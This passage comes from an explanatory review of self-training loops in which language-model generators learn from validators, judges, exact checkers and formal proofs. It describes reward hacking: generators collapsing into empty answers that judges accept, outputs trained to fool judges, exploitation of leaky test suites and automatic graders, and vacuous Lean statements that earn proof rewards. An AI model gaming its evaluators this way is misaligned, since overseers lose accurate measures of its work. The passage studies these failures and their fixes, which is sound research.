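The method depends on correct references. If a reference explanation contained the false account of lift, the validator would learn to require it. Wu and Raghunathan also trained the generator with the validator's feedback, which raised the generator's accuracy even on first attempts. But they rewarded the generator using true answers, kept the validator fixed and ran only one round, so they didn't test whether a retrained validator would still catch the errors of a generator that learns from its verdicts over many rounds.

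Operators can also train a judge on its known mistakes. In an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu (2026) that Gupta and Joshi review, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. After the researchers fine-tuned the judge on examples of bad input it had wrongly accepted, the average number of false accepts per run fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few very bad runs had raised the original average.

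This hardening prevented all eight collapses that false accepts had caused across two problem sets, but a new search still found bad inputs that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The hardening fixed known weaknesses and left others that the generator hadn't yet found. The result comes from a single pairing of generator and judge.

Training against a stronger judge can leave errors that are harder for everyone else to detect. In a study by Liu and colleagues (2026), generators learned to exploit ordinary language-model judges of every size, according to Gupta and Joshi. Training against a reasoning judge produced outputs that also fooled the standard judge. One model trained this way reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by a language model.

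One possible explanation is that a strong training judge removes the errors that other judges would catch and leaves the ones they also miss. An audit by another language model could then show success just as the remaining errors became harder to detect. The operators would need a different kind of check, such as the test of students in the science loop.

### Limiting how far the generator moves

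A KL penalty keeps the generator closer to its starting point without changing the validator. The table shows the ideal result in the science loop for several penalty weights, using the judge's average acceptance rate for each type of answer as the score.

| Penalty weight β | Good answers | Visible errors | Blind-spot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 75.7% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
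| 0.2 | 93.8% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | under 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.05 | 80.2% | under 0.1% | 19.8% |
| 0.03 | 51.7% | under 0.1% | 48.3% |

Weakening a strong penalty lets training remove many more visible errors, but it also lets blind-spot errors grow. Good answers are most common when β is a little below 0.2, but operators can't find that value from the judge's acceptance rate, which keeps rising as the penalty weakens. No value of β reduces blind-spot errors relative to good answers, because the judge always prefers the errors. Mixing in reference data similarly limits how much the model changes, which also holds back some useful learning.

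A KL penalty can turn the slower learning caused by random errors into a permanent loss of accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis in which accuracy under the penalty settles at a level that depends on J. Suppose a model starts with half its answers correct and the penalty weight β is 0.5. With a perfect validator, it can reach 88% correct. With a validator that makes random errors and has a J of 0.4, it can reach only 69%, and further training doesn't close the gap.

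Gao and colleagues found that early stopping has much the same effect. It also avoids the need to choose β in advance. Operators need an independent check to know when to stop, but it can be as small as the one Shafayat and colleagues used. In the science loop, the share of good answers falls only slowly after its peak in round 3, so stopping slightly late loses few good answers. But the model from round 3 still makes blind-spot errors, and stopping doesn't fix them.

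Stopping after a small, fixed number of rounds requires no monitoring but can lose most of the benefit. In the games experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 13.6% of projects launched cleanly after one round, 30.9% after two and 42.2% after three. Stopping after the first round would have lost about 85% of the gain.

The best number of rounds can also differ between problems. Wu and Raghunathan measured how often their system found at least one correct solution in many attempts. That rate peaked partway through the revisions, and the peak often came later on harder problems. A limit that suits easy problems may therefore be too low for hard ones.

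### Exact checkers

For some tasks, a computer can check every output against a precise rule. A correctly implemented checker rejects every output that breaks the rule, so the loop can't learn from those outputs. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested how far self-training goes with this kind of checker.

In the tasks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to write short programs that transform text, such as names or dates. The model received two examples of the transformation and wrote several candidate programs. An interpreter ran each program on further examples that the model hadn't received. Only programs that also got these right became training data.

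Strozzi ran two rounds of training, four times from the start, and measured how often at least one of eight programs was correct. The first round raised this rate by an average of 7.2 points on easier tasks and 5.1 on harder ones. The second added 1.9 and 2.8 points. The results with more attempts show what the model lost in the process. These figures come from one of the four runs:

| Model | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
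|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

With 64 attempts, the starting model did better than the trained one in all four runs. Training had made common solutions more likely and some rare ones less likely. An exact checker removes wrong programs but doesn't preserve variety among the right ones.

The shrinking gains may be specific to this set-up, which used one small model, one kind of task and only two rounds. In Zhou and colleagues' games experiment, each of the three rounds brought a substantial gain. They added each round's accepted projects to the earlier ones, while Strozzi trained each new model only on the latest round's programs. The games model also started from a much lower success rate, so it had more room to improve.

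The two studies have more similar findings about where the gains came from. Zhou and colleagues' starting model did not solve four of the game tasks in 32 attempts, but it solved each of them at least three times in 512. Self-training made these rare successes far more common, so one attempt by the trained model was equivalent to about 25 to 35 by the original.

Strozzi's experiment also shows how much the checker's tests matter. With 64 attempts, the starting model found a program that fitted both visible examples on 79.0% of the easier tasks, but a correct one on only 68.0%. On 11% of these tasks, then, every program that fitted the examples was wrong. A loop that checked only those two examples would have accepted such programs and trained on them.

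Operators can sometimes close these gaps by repairing the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 leakiest test suites in a set of programming exercises would remove about half of the false accepts. In another study they review, securing the automatic graders for tasks in which models use software tools cut the exploitation rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. These repairs take work on each task and fix only the faults someone finds.

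Formal proofs offer the strictest check, but like the Lean proofs described earlier, they certify only the formal statement, not the problem it was translated from. Suppose the intended claim is that every number of a certain kind is prime, but the formal version mistakenly covers only whole numbers greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so the statement is true and easy to prove, but the proof is no evidence for the original claim. If the generator writes its own formal statements, a loop that rewards completed proofs could favour empty statements like this one.

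Such faults occur in published benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) of five sets of Lean problems. It reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. The findings included trivially true statements, which inflate scores, and statements that were impossible to prove, which lower them. Before operators use such a set in a loop, someone who understands the original problems needs to compare them with their formal versions.
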